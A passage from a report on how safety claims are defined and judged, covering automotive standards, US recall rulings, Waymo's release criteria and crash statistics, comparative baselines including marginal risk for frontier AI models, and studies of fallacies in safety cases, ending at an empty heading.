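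Koopman and Widen add that ISO 26262 does not explicitly require anyone to add up the risks of separate hazards, the same gap as in Holloway's example. They also see controllability as a problem for a vehicle without a driver. In an ordinary car, the driver can often recover from a fault, but on the shuttle there may be nobody who can.

### Criteria that the developer chooses

When the shuttle braked for a poster of a footballer, both pieces of software met their specifications. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers problems like this, which come from incomplete specifications or limits in the technology, such as a camera system that can't distinguish a picture from a person. It keeps the ISO 26262 definition of safety, but the developer has to choose acceptance criteria, which represent the absence of unreasonable risk, and validation targets, which specify the evidence needed to show that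 the vehicle meets those criteria.

For example, the operator could choose as its acceptance criterion that needless braking injures fewer than one passenger per 100,000 km. By the rule of three, a suitable validation target would be 300,000 km without such an injury. Both are definite enough to test, but ISO 21448 doesn't set a maximum injury rate, so an operator could choose a limit of 10 injuries per 100,000 km and need only 30,000 km. *Toward a Harmonized Approach* (2025) recommends criteria both for the vehicle's overall statistics and for particular scenarios. With a separate limit for stops beside the school, the vehicle could fail there even if its overall injury rate were acceptable.

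The developer also has to argue that hazardous situations nobody has thought of contribute little risk. Koopman and Widen doubt that this is always possible before release, because there may be a very large number of very rare hazards. If there are 10,000 such hazards and the shuttle meets each once every 10 million km on average, it will meet one about every 1,000 km. A 300,000 km test would reveal only about 3% of them, so fixing every hazard found would leave about 97% of the risk.

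UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around the safety case. It requires attention to the vehicle's overall risk and counts damage to property and the environment as losses. It also lists many topics to consider and includes provisions for monitoring vehicles in use. But it defines "safe" as having an acceptable level of remaining risk "as defined by the safety case", so whoever writes the safety case decides what "safe" means. The shuttle's operator could choose a strict or lenient injury rate, and a reviewer would have to judge whether the choice was defensible.

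*Unreasonable risk* (2025), a glossary entry from the European project FAME, calls a risk unreasonable if it is higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) finds that UN and EU rules for automated driving also use human driving as the baseline, but the UN rule doesn't tie that baseline to the conditions in which the vehicle is designed to work. A developer could therefore be unsure whether to compare a vehicle with drivers in general or with drivers on the same kind of road.

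The definitions may still change. The 2018 edition of ISO 26262 remains current, and the next was not expected until 2027, according to UL's *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024). ISO's project page for *Road vehicles* still listed part 8 as a draft on 14 October 2026. UL 4600 is in its third edition, which added self-driving trucks in March 2023, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023). Two newer ISO guidance documents, ISO/TS 5083 on designing and validating automated driving systems and ISO/PAS 8800 on AI components in vehicles, use the existing idea of unreasonable risk and leave others to set the tolerable accident rate.

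### How American courts filled the gap

Title 49 of the U.S. Code defines motor vehicle safety as performance that protects the public against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury when accidents happen. The wording comes from the Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. A manufacturer that finds a safety-related defect must notify owners and repair it, so courts have mostly interpreted the phrase in recall disputes, after parts had started to break.

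The leading rulings came from the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. In the early 1960s, General Motors fitted about 200,000 pickup trucks with a type of wheel that could fail suddenly. The government collected statements from 160 owners reporting 436 failures, and the company blamed overloading. Judge Leventhal (1975), in *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation*, held that a vehicle has a defect if it suffers "a significant number of failures in normal operation", and that normal operation includes overloading the manufacturer could have foreseen. He found that Congress chose the word "unreasonable" to signal a commonsense balance between safety and cost.

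Leventhal gave no figure for "significant". In *United States v. General Motors Corp* (1987), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia later explained that the word means any number that isn't trivial. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) had declined to adopt a general definition of a safety-related defect because it thought everything depended on the facts of each case.

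A second case concerned the pitman arm, a steering part, in Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960. When it broke, the driver lost control of the car. General Motors had sold six times as many replacements as for the adjacent model years. The company's expert predicted that the 40,000 cars still on the road would cause two more injuries, with less than a 1% chance of a death. In the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors Corporation* (1977), the majority held that the risk was unreasonable anyway, because a vital part kept failing on the road. They apparently did not think of "unreasonable" as a level of expected harm, since the expected harm was tiny.

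The government did worse when it had no broken parts to show, as in *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (D.C. Cir. 1988), which it lost. It claimed that General Motors' X-cars skidded because their rear wheels locked too early under braking. The judges contrasted its circumstantial evidence with the earlier cases, where the record "abounded with broken wheels and failed pitman arms".

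### From recall to release

Before the shuttle's first trip, none of its parts has failed on the road. If the operator could show safety by pointing out that nobody had found an unreasonable risk, any new vehicle would pass, however bad its design. The burden of proof would also fall on the wrong party. In a recall case the government has to prove that a defect exists, but in a safety case the developer has to convince somebody else that the vehicle is safe.

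A recall also needs a specific defect. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman points out that regulators don't usually recall a car for crashing more often than other cars if nobody can identify the reason. He imagines a city where every automated car drives as well as an average 18-year-old. The roads could become more dangerous, because most human drivers are older and safer, but there might be no defect to repair.

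American law does not always require evidence of injuries. One judge in the Cadillac case, who dissented in part, wrote that proof of the defect early in the cars' life would have been enough, "without waiting to see how many people would be hurt or killed". NHTSA's 2016 *Enforcement Guidance Bulletin* treats vulnerabilities in automated technology as defects if they pose an unreasonable risk, but someone still has to find a particular vulnerability.

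*Quick Look At Redefining Safety* (Koopman, 2025), a set of slides for a talk, concludes that absence of unreasonable risk "means not dangerous enough to be recalled". This is a fair description of American enforcement. It is too harsh as a reading of ISO 26262, because a society could judge a car's crash rate unacceptable without knowing its cause, and the standard requires a lot of work before release. But the standard never states what society has judged unacceptable, so a manufacturer that wants a firm meaning may well fall back on what regulators have recalled.

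### Waymo's twelve criteria

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has published its own way of deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists 12 criteria that the company reviews before it approves a new release. The last column below is a judgement about what people outside Waymo could measure.

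| Criterion | What Waymo assesses | Measurable from outside? |
|---|---|---|
| System safety | Whether engineers have analysed the hazards and met the resulting requirements | No |
| Cybersecurity | How easily attackers could exploit weaknesses, and the consequences | No |
| Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks | No |
| Collision avoidance testing | Responses to conflicts that other road users start, compared with a reference driver | No |
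| Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles, by severity, compared with human drivers | Actual collisions, after release |
| Impeded progress | Improper stops, stranded vehicles and slow driving | Some incidents, after release |
| Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of compliance | Some violations, after release |
| Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists | Collisions with them, after release |
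| High severity | Coverage of situations that could cause serious injury, and performance in them | Hardly, because serious crashes are rare |
| Conservative severity estimates | Whether engineers have dealt with every bug, assuming the worst plausible harm | No |
| Risk management | Whether staff resolve risks above "very low" on time | No |
| Field safety | Monitoring of the fleet for new risks | Only public suspensions of service |

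This process demands much more than waiting for a recall. However, outsiders can't check whether Waymo has met any of the criteria, because Favarò and colleagues leave out the targets. Emergency responders in San Francisco, for example, reported 55 cases of robotaxis interfering with their work, and the fire department's count later rose to 74. Outsiders can't tell from such counts whether a company has exceeded a limit it hasn't published. Favarò and colleagues answer that industry and regulators should agree on minimum benchmarks, but only after a more precise discussion of what to measure.

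Waymo does have internal targets, which staff responsible for each method recommend, a committee of senior leaders reviews, and a safety board approves before each evaluation. This procedure, if followed, prevents Waymo from moving a threshold after seeing the results, as the shuttle's operator did with its injury count. The board also limits how many miles a new release may drive. If new shuttle software might injure up to 2 people per 100,000 km, a limit of 10,000 km would keep the expected number of injuries to 0.2 at most.

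The board makes its final decision by qualitative judgement. No criterion outranks the others, and a single failing indicator seldom decides the outcome, although single events have blocked releases. Favarò and colleagues explain that nobody can yet combine such different sources of risk into one number, which is probably true. But this means two boards could reach different decisions from the same 12 results. For anyone outside the company, "no unreasonable risk" comes close to meaning that Waymo's board has approved the release. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) expresses the hope that publishing the criteria will help officials and the public understand what "safe enough" looks like. The published criteria show them what Waymo considers, but not how much risk it accepts.

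### Koopman's replacement

Koopman and Widen want to replace the definition with one under which a system is acceptable if it "meets all safety constraints as shown by a safety case". A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. Losses include harm to society, such as the delay to a fire engine caused by a stopped robotaxi, which ISO 26262 would probably miss. They also remove the usual restriction to a given environment, because a driverless vehicle has to detect when it has left that environment. The shuttle's operator could therefore not dismiss a collision by saying that low sun had put the shuttle outside its intended conditions.

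Koopman gives eight examples of constraints. An automated vehicle should:

- cause no more harm overall than comparable human-driven vehicles (positive risk balance)
- avoid crashes as well as a competent professional driver
- not shift risk onto an identifiable group of road users
- have no unresolved defects of the kind that lead to recalls
- obey the rules of the road unless it has a good reason not to
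- never behave in a way that could cost a human driver their licence
- conform to the industry's safety and security standards
- not make the whole transport system more dangerous, for example by drawing passengers away from buses.

Absence of unreasonable risk is now only the fourth item on the list. A vehicle has to meet every constraint, so one violation refutes the claim that it is acceptable, however good its average. If hospital patients fell far more often on the shuttle than on the old bus, the shuttle would be unacceptable even if it injured fewer people overall.

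Several of the constraints are still vague. Koopman rules out a "substantive" increase in a group's risk and allows "justifiable" departures from the rules of the road. He wants stakeholders to have a say in the thresholds, but their demands may conflict. Parents might want the shuttle to brake hard at the slightest sign of a child, while the hospital wants a strict limit on hard braking. If no setting satisfies both, the shuttle can't be acceptable until somebody relaxes a constraint. The proposal doesn't specify who should relax it, though it would make the conflict visible.

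### Why a standard might leave the number out

An open definition can stay useful when conditions change in ways its writers did not expect. In 1966, American roads had about 5.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than four times the recent rate. If Congress had written that figure into the Act as the limit of reasonable risk, the limit would now protect almost nobody. Because Congress wrote "unreasonable" instead, NHTSA could apply the Act to automated driving 50 years later. When the first edition of UL 4600 came out, Koopman, who led its development, made a similar point in a statement from Underwriters Laboratories, saying that the safety case approach gave flexibility without "overly constraining the use of this quickly evolving technology".

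This is a good reason to leave the number out of a standard, which may go nine years between editions, but a poor one to leave it out of a safety case, which covers one version of one vehicle and can change with every release. ISO 21448 already leaves the definition open and requires each developer to choose criteria. Koopman and Widen warn that without such a requirement, companies that care mainly about compliance have a strong incentive to choose whichever interpretation costs them least.

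A developer can choose its criteria in advance without publishing them, as Waymo did with its targets. The town could ask the shuttle's operator to publish its limit on passenger injuries before the service starts, and to reconsider that limit every two years as expectations change.

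## Claims of being at least as safe as a baseline

A comparative claim states that a system is at least as safe as some baseline. The town and the operator could argue for months about how many passenger injuries are acceptable, but it would be easier to ask whether the shuttle injures more people than the old bus did. The town put up with the bus's injuries for years, so the bus company's records already provide a threshold, and nobody has to define "acceptable". A comparative claim therefore seems to avoid vagueness. It also seems falsifiable. If the bus injured 4 people per 100,000 km and the shuttle injures 8 per 100,000 km, measured over a long enough distance, the claim is false.

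### Railways and the death rate of children

French rules for railways and metros require a new line, or a major change to an old one, to be at least as safe overall as existing systems that provide a comparable service. This principle is called GAME ("globalement au moins équivalent", or "overall at least equivalent"). Because only overall safety is compared, a driverless metro may add some risk at the platform doors if it removes more risk elsewhere, such as the risk of a driver passing a red signal.

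GAME requires a comparable predecessor. A German approach, minimum endogenous mortality, instead uses the death rate of the age group least likely to die as its baseline. In the European railway standard EN 50126, this group is children aged about 5 to 15 in developed countries, and the reference figure is 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new system must not add noticeably to that rate. The usual calculation assumes that each person is exposed to about 20 technical systems and allows for a 5% increase from each, which gives a limit of 10⁻⁵ a year. The school crossing attendant's yearly risk of death from the shuttle, 1 in 100,000, would be exactly at the limit.

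Engineers can apply this limit without arguing over the word "acceptable", but only because the figures of 5% and 20 systems are conventions. The reference figure is also old. Children in rich countries now die less often than that, so recalculating the limit today would make it stricter. In practice, engineers use the limit as a fixed number, although it originally came from a comparison.

### From trains to human drivers

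Self-driving cars had no driverless predecessor, so the natural baseline was the human driver. In 2017, an ethics commission appointed by the German transport ministry published 20 rules for automated driving. One is that authorities should license automated systems only if they are expected to reduce harm compared with human driving, which the commission called "a positive balance of risks". The commission treated this as a minimum and wanted manufacturers to keep reducing harm afterwards. Another rule limits the trade-offs by forbidding those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people not involved in traffic.

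Britain chose a stricter baseline. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles with two aims. Authorised vehicles should be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and British roads should be safer with these vehicles than without them. The government said in 2022 that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are tired, distracted or drunk. A vehicle could therefore make the roads safer without being as safe as a careful and competent driver.

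British courts already use almost the same phrase to judge careless driving, which is driving that falls below the standard of a competent and careful driver. A court can apply this standard to a particular manoeuvre, but nobody records how far careful drivers travel, so their crash rate is unknown. The government gathered evidence for the principles between June and September 2025, and planned to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027. Unless the final principles include a crash rate or a way to estimate one, two reviewers could know everything about the shuttle's collision with the cyclist and still disagree about whether a careful driver would have avoided it.

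### One shuttle and several verdicts

Suppose that after nine passengers fell in the trial, the operator made the shuttle brake more gently. Fewer passengers now fall, but the shuttle takes longer to stop for people in the road. The invented figures below are injuries per million kilometres for the shuttle and for human drivers carrying the same passengers on the same route.

| | Passengers | Pedestrians and cyclists | Total |
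|---|---|---|---|
| Average driver | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Sober driver in a modern vehicle | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Shuttle | 20 | 20 | 40 |

The shuttle injures 20% fewer people than the average driver but a third more than the sober driver in a modern vehicle. The claim "at least as safe as a human driver" is therefore true if the baseline is the average driver and false if it is the sober one in a modern vehicle, even though every number in the table is exact.

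The total also hides a shift in who gets hurt. Compared with the average driver, the shuttle halves injuries to passengers and doubles injuries to pedestrians and cyclists. It would pass a rule like GAME, which is about overall safety, but fail Koopman's constraint against shifting risk onto an identifiable group. The German commission would probably object too, since the pedestrians didn't choose to ride the shuttle.

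Even the total depends on how injuries are weighted by severity, which the phrase "at least as safe" doesn't specify. A pedestrian hit by a shuttle usually suffers more than a passenger who falls. If each pedestrian or cyclist injury counts as three passenger injuries, the average driver scores 70 and the shuttle 80, which makes the shuttle worse than both baselines. The shuttle is at least as safe as the average driver only if a pedestrian or cyclist injury counts for no more than two passenger injuries.

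The operator also has to choose which roads and dates the human baseline covers. If the human figures came from the whole county, they would include motorways, which have hardly any pedestrians, and human drivers would seem safer than they are beside the school. If automatic emergency braking in ordinary vehicles cut the average driver's total from 50 to 35 over ten years, an unchanged shuttle that was once safer than the average driver would become less safe. The operator could fix the baseline on the day of approval or recalculate it every year. These are different promises, so the operator should state in the claim which one it is making.

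### How far a fleet has to drive

Given a baseline, the rule of three shows how much driving the comparison needs. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, RAND Corporation, 2016) applies it to deaths on American roads, which had a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no worse, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without killing anyone. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

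One death in that time would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. To measure the death rate to within 20%, the fleet would have to drive about 8.8 billion miles. Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so just under 4 million miles without an injury would be enough for a comparison of injury rates. A company can therefore have convincing evidence about injuries many years before it has any about deaths.

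### Waymo's crash record

Waymo's driverless taxis have provided the most data. The latest peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo lists, by its researcher Kusano and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The clearest difference was in collisions between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's rate of crashes with injuries was 96% below the human rate (95% interval 87% to 99%). None of the 11 crash types was significantly more common for Waymo than for human drivers.

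Waymo has since used the same methods to extend the comparison to 271.3 million miles, through June 2026. Its baseline is all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, excluding motorways, and it gives more weight to the streets where its taxis drive most. Waymo counts every crash, regardless of fault, and an injury to anyone involved.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, has made an independent check. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Companies have to report even scratches to the federal government, while people often don't report minor crashes to the police. The researchers therefore read the description of each incident and kept only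 those they judged a reasonable person would have reported. These made up 22% of the reports from all companies and included 64 driverless Waymo crashes.

| Data | Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, 271.3 million miles | Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% (79–85%) |
| Company, 271.3 million miles | Airbag deployment | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% (77–85%) |
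| Company, 271.3 million miles | Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% (85–99%) |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Any crash worth reporting | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% (60–75%) |
| IIHS, about 50 million miles | Nonfatal injury | 0.28 | 1.49 | 81% (68–89%) |

(The intervals for the company's data are approximate. They follow from its crash counts if the human rates are treated as exact.)

Both datasets show large reductions in injuries that chance can't explain. The results are less certain for particular groups and places. Teoh and colleagues found only three crashes with cyclists, so Waymo's rate could have been anywhere from 62% lower than the human rate to 3.7 times as high. With five times the mileage, Waymo counts 9 crashes that injured cyclists, compared with the 65 expected from its baseline. The reduction in reportable crashes ranged from 76% in Phoenix to 35% in San Francisco. In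 Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human rate, though that figure is based on very few crashes.

### Which human drivers?

The baselines behind these results differ more than the results do. In San Francisco, Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while the human rate in the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues is 1.27. Waymo adjusts for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police, and for the busy streets where its taxis drive. The IIHS study makes neither adjustment and averages over the whole urban area. It also excludes Waymo crashes with complaints too minor for most people to report, so its reduction in injury crashes in San Francisco, 76%, isn't far from Waymo's 90%. Comparing Waymo's own count with the IIHS human rate would give a reduction of only 47%, but this would be unfair to Waymo because only its count includes those minor injuries.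 A claim that uses "human drivers in San Francisco" as its baseline therefore also has to specify how crashes are counted on both sides.

A common objection is that the average human is too easy to beat. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) notes that the average includes drunk drivers and many older cars without safety technology. Streetsblog (2026), reporting on the IIHS study, also considered the human standard far too low. Waymo replies that it wants to measure its effect on the status quo, which includes drunk drivers, and that nobody knows how many miles sober drivers cover. This is a good reason to use the average when estimating whether roads have become safer, but it doesn't show that Waymo's taxis meet a standard like Britain's careful and competent driver.

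Data on newer cars partly fill the gap. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven vehicles and 90% lower than for the latest generation of them. Not all drivers of those newer cars were sober, but by Waymo's injury figures, a safer group of drivers would need an injury crash rate 82% below the average to match Waymo's. If sober, attentive drivers in modern cars had half the average rate, Waymo would still have 64% fewer injury crashes than they do.

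### Empty cars and company-written reports

A driverless taxi may be empty, whereas a human-driven car always has a driver who can be hurt. About half of the Waymo vehicles in the IIHS sample had no occupants. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found that 28% of the more serious driverless crashes across companies involved an injury, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. The share was 44% for occupied driverless vehicles, so empty vehicles accounted for about 42% of the gap.

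Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that its reduction in airbag deployments is as large as its reduction in injuries. The IIHS data support this. If the empty Waymos' crashes had injured people as often as the occupied ones' did, and every crash of unknown severity were counted as an injury for both Waymo and human drivers, Waymo's rate would be about 66% below the human rate instead of 75%. So empty cars explain some of the advantage, but not most of it. Teoh and colleagues add that having fewer people at risk may be a real benefit, unless the empty trips add too much traffic.

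Another weakness is that the companies write the crash descriptions themselves. Jang told a language model to classify the descriptions only by which parts of the vehicles touched, but it still recognised only 7 of the 26 crashes in which, according to the contact data, the automated vehicle had hit the other one. Jang attributes this to how the companies frame their accounts. The model also rated 7.5% of injury crashes as not worth reporting because the description left out the injury. Human readers could make similar mistakes, although errors of that size could not produce a 68% reduction.

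Some of the data are biased against the companies. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the automated vehicle was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was, even though the automated vehicle was hit more often. Operators tow a car that can't resume driving itself, even if it has little damage. The truth of a claim like "fewer tow-away crashes than human drivers" would therefore depend partly on how a company collects its vehicles.

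Nobody can do a similar calculation for most other companies. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. If a rival claimed to be safer than human drivers, outsiders would have crash reports but not the mileage needed to calculate a crash rate. Waymo's results also don't carry over to other roads. Analysts quoted by Quartz (2026) caution that Waymo's taxis drive only on urban roads that the company has already mapped.

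### Injuries are not deaths

The data are much less informative about deaths. In the IIHS study, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo would have had 1.1 fatal crashes on average in 50 million miles, with about a one in three chance of having none. It had none, but this is hardly any evidence that its fatal crash rate is at least as low as that of human drivers.

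Waymo has now driven almost the 275 million miles in Kalra and Paddock's calculation, but that calculation assumes no deaths. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit a row of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a person in another car. The human baseline includes drivers in the same position as the Waymo, so a fair comparison has to count this crash, even though few people would blame the Waymo for it.

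At the IIHS human rate, a fleet would have about six fatal crashes in 271 million miles. It would have about a 6% chance of two or fewer, so even a record of two would fall just short of the usual 95% confidence. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to draw a statistical conclusion, and it doesn't publish deaths as a separate category. It points instead to a simulation of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which its software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

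It is reasonable to expect fewer deaths from a fleet with 95% fewer serious crashes, because violent collisions cause both deaths and serious injuries. The inference could fail if the software had a rare fault that usually killed people when it occurred, since such a fault would cause few serious injuries to warn of it. The operating data therefore support a claim that Waymo's taxis injure fewer people than average drivers do on the same city streets, but don't yet support the same claim about deaths.

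They also describe the past. Waymo's figures combine many software releases, because splitting the miles by release would leave too few for each one. A new release could be worse than the average of its predecessors without changing the total much for months. This is one reason Waymo relies on its safety case, rather than this comparison, to show that its taxis are "safe enough". Teoh and colleagues likewise warn that a lower crash rate than humans does not by itself make a deployment "safe", and in IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president qualifies his conclusion with "on a limited scale".

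### Marginal risk in frontier AI

Developers of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, increasingly make comparative claims too. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) defines marginal risk as the difference in risk from a chosen baseline, and compares it to the French railway rule. For example, a developer might claim that its model gives a would-be poisoner no more help than a search engine does.

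It makes sense to compare a model's risk with a baseline. If every library has the same instructions, a model that repeats them adds little danger, and withholding it would protect hardly anyone. But Ziosi and colleagues find that developers use very different baselines, including human performance, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model and competitors' models. A claim of "no significant marginal risk" could therefore be true relative to a competitor's latest model and false relative to a search engine.

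Baselines that include other AI models have a further problem, because each release can raise the baseline for the next. Suppose 1% of untrained people who attempt a dangerous laboratory procedure without AI succeed. Developers agree to release a model only if it raises the success rate by no more than a fifth over the best model already available. The first release may bring the rate to 1.2%, the second to 1.44%, and the eighth to 4.3%, more than four times the original rate, even though every developer has kept the rule. Ziosi and colleagues call this a "boiling frog" dynamic and think that competition between developers may make it worse.

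A stricter rule, that no model may be riskier than the last, would prevent the drift only if developers could measure small differences. In an experiment with 1,000 people in each group, success rates of 1% and 1.2% would mean about 10 and 12 successes. No statistical test could distinguish these, so the developer could honestly report that it found no significant increase. Medical researchers call a similar problem "biocreep", in which a series of drugs, each found to be not much worse than the last, can end with one that barely works.

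Two developers can also justify their models by using each other's as the baseline. If both models give the same dangerous help, each developer can correctly say that withdrawing its own would change little. Neither claim covers withdrawing both, which might change a lot. Human drivers are a steadier baseline for Waymo because a new release of its software doesn't make the average driver more dangerous.

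The overall comparison that GAME allows is also harder to make for AI models. For the shuttle, the town had to decide how many falls equal one injured pedestrian. For an AI model, somebody would have to weigh help with cyberattacks against help with weapons, or either against discrimination and the loss of privacy. Ziosi and colleagues doubt that such different harms can be measured on a common scale, and find that developers often leave out the criteria for combining them.

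A developer could limit the drift by reporting risk against two baselines, the best models now available and conditions at a fixed date before such models existed. In the example, the eighth release would then be reported as 20% more dangerous than the seventh and more than four times as dangerous as having no AI. The fixed baseline would become harder to measure, since search engines now include AI answers and few people still work without them. Developers would have to preserve the old conditions for their control groups, or at least keep the original results.

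## What reviewers find in real safety cases

The shuttle is an invented example, so the faults in its safety case show only what can go wrong. To find out how often engineers make such mistakes, somebody has to read real safety cases. The few researchers who have done this used small samples, and experiments on reviewers are even rarer.

### Three safety cases and 45 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues suspected from earlier accident analyses that safety arguments often contain fallacies. In a study published in 2006, they found eight publicly available industrial safety arguments, from fields such as air traffic, railways and nuclear power, and chose three that people without specialist knowledge could follow. Two of the researchers read each one separately, marked every passage where the reasoning seemed faulty, and then agreed on a final list.

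| Safety case | Part reviewed | Agreed fallacies | Of these, misleading use of language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation (flying aircraft closer together over Europe) | 9 pages of diagrams | 29 | 4 |
| Opalinus Clay (burying radioactive waste in Switzerland) | 22 pages of text | 2 | 0 |
| Whole airspace (a unified air traffic system for Europe) | 2 pages of diagrams | 14 | 6 |
| Total | 33 pages | 45 | 10 |

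The most common fallacy, with 16 instances, was supporting a claim with the wrong reasons. For example, the vertical separation case claims that there is "sufficient direct evidence" that the design of the pilots' training is valid. Only one of the four premises is relevant to the design's validity. The other three state that somebody has specified parts of the training, but a fully specified course can still teach the wrong things.

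The count of 10 language faults probably understates how much of the wording was vague. The training claim states no threshold for "sufficient", but the reviewers objected to the premises instead. The Opalinus Clay case claims to treat uncertainties in a "pessimistic or conservative" way, and the reviewers objected only that it gave no evidence for this. They could also have asked what "conservative" meant.

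The whole-airspace case had the most language faults in the fewest pages. Its top-level goal was "the airspace is safe", with no period, threshold or list of people at risk. The study doesn't list the six faulty passages, so it's unclear whether this goal is one of them. The reviewers found the Opalinus Clay case the most compelling of the three. Its claims are more definite. One is that the clay is stable enough for the facility to meet its safety requirements for at least ten million years, and another compares radioactive releases with natural levels. With only three documents, this contrast could be a coincidence.

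The reviewers often disagreed about which language was misleading. In the vertical separation case, each flagged two passages, with none in common. In the whole-airspace case, the first reviewer flagged two and the second flagged those two plus four more. Overall, the second reviewer found eight language faults, including only two of the first reviewer's four. If the second reviewer also found half of all the language faults, there were about 16, and both reviewers missed about six. This estimate is very rough, because it relies on very few findings and assumes that every fault was equally easy to spot. But it suggests that a single reviewer could miss many of a safety case's language faults.

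The study has other limits. Two of the three documents were preliminary, so engineers might have corrected them before anyone relied on them. The reviewers were also testing their own hypothesis that fallacies are common. They examined the reasoning but not the systems, so the study doesn't show whether any of the 45 fallacies put anyone in danger.

### A checklist of 33 fallacies

Greenwell and colleagues then made a checklist for engineers without training in logic. They started with five general catalogues of fallacies, the longest of which had 107 entries, and removed those they thought unlikely in safety arguments, such as emotional appeals and deliberate deception. This left 33 fallacies in eight groups. The five linguistic fallacies and circular definition matter most for top-level claims. The table gives their usual meanings, with examples from the shuttle.

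| Fallacy | Usual meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ambiguity | A phrase has several meanings, and the context doesn't settle which one applies | "The shuttle stops for people at the crossing" (waiting to cross, or already crossing?) |
| Equivocation | A word changes its meaning between steps of the argument | "The brakes are safe, so the ride is safe" |
| Suppressed quantification | The author leaves out "all", "most" or "some" | "Passengers hold the rail" |
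| Vacuous explanation | An explanation only restates what it should explain | "The shuttle avoids collisions because of its collision-avoidance ability" |
| Vagueness | A term has no clear boundary | "Passengers rarely fall" |
| Circular definition | The author defines a key term so that the claim is trivially true | "'Safe' means operated in accordance with this safety case" |

Readers easily overlook suppressed quantification, where a claim omits "all", "most" or "some", because the sentence still sounds complete. "Passengers hold the rail" may be true of most passengers, but most of those who fall are not holding it.

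The list of 33 fallacies does not include unfalsifiability. The nearest entries are "arguing from ignorance" (citing a lack of evidence against a claim without having searched for any) and "ignoring available counter-evidence". Neither describes the shuttle's operator, who acknowledged both collisions and explained them away. A reviewer could check for every fallacy on the list without asking what observation would refute the top-level claim.

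Greenwell and colleagues planned controlled trials in which students and professional engineers would look for fallacious arguments, some with the checklist and some without. No results seem to have followed. Graydon's 2015 survey, *Formal Assurance Arguments*, discusses the study and the checklist but mentions no such trial, and it proposes new experiments on reviewers. So it is still unclear whether the checklist helps people find more faults.

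### Defeaters in published arguments

*A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) draws on a search of 20 years of literature for defeaters. Many papers contained part of a safety case but no defeaters, and the search produced only six safety arguments from 10 papers, including the team's own work on small drones. The paper sorts the defeaters into seven categories: logical fallacies, problems in the operating context, invalid evidence, faulty requirements, structural weaknesses, adversarial attacks and uncertainty.

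Gohar and colleagues don't report how many defeaters fell into each category, so we can't tell from their study how common unclear claims are. Two of the 38 sub-types they list are directly about unclear wording. One is misleading use of language, as in an instruction to use a drone battery "fresh off the charger", which doesn't specify how long the battery has been charging. The other is ambiguous requirements, such as a maximum radio range that might or might not allow for trees and buildings. Greenwell's five linguistic fallacies are a single entry because Gohar and colleagues took the categories from the earlier study's tallies.

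The usual way of writing a defeater may also lead reviewers away from undefined words. Gohar and colleagues phrase most of theirs as exceptions, such as that the battery has enough charge for the flight "unless the battery monitor is uncalibrated". An exception like this takes the claim's meaning for granted, so a reviewer looking for undefined words would need to challenge the wording itself. A reviewer could write 50 exceptions to "the shuttle is acceptably safe", including ice and frozen door seals, without asking what "acceptably" means.

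Defeaters can be vague too, and "The shuttle may be unsafe in bad weather" is hardly easier to test than the claim it attacks. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) reviews 46 papers and finds that engineers still document defeaters inconsistently. It proposes a standard card with 16 criteria, including the reason for the challenge and the conditions in which it applies. A card for the shuttle might specify rain heavier than 10 mm an hour and the sensor it affects. Gohar and colleagues tried the cards on two case studies but haven't yet tested whether the cards help other reviewers.

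### Automatic detection

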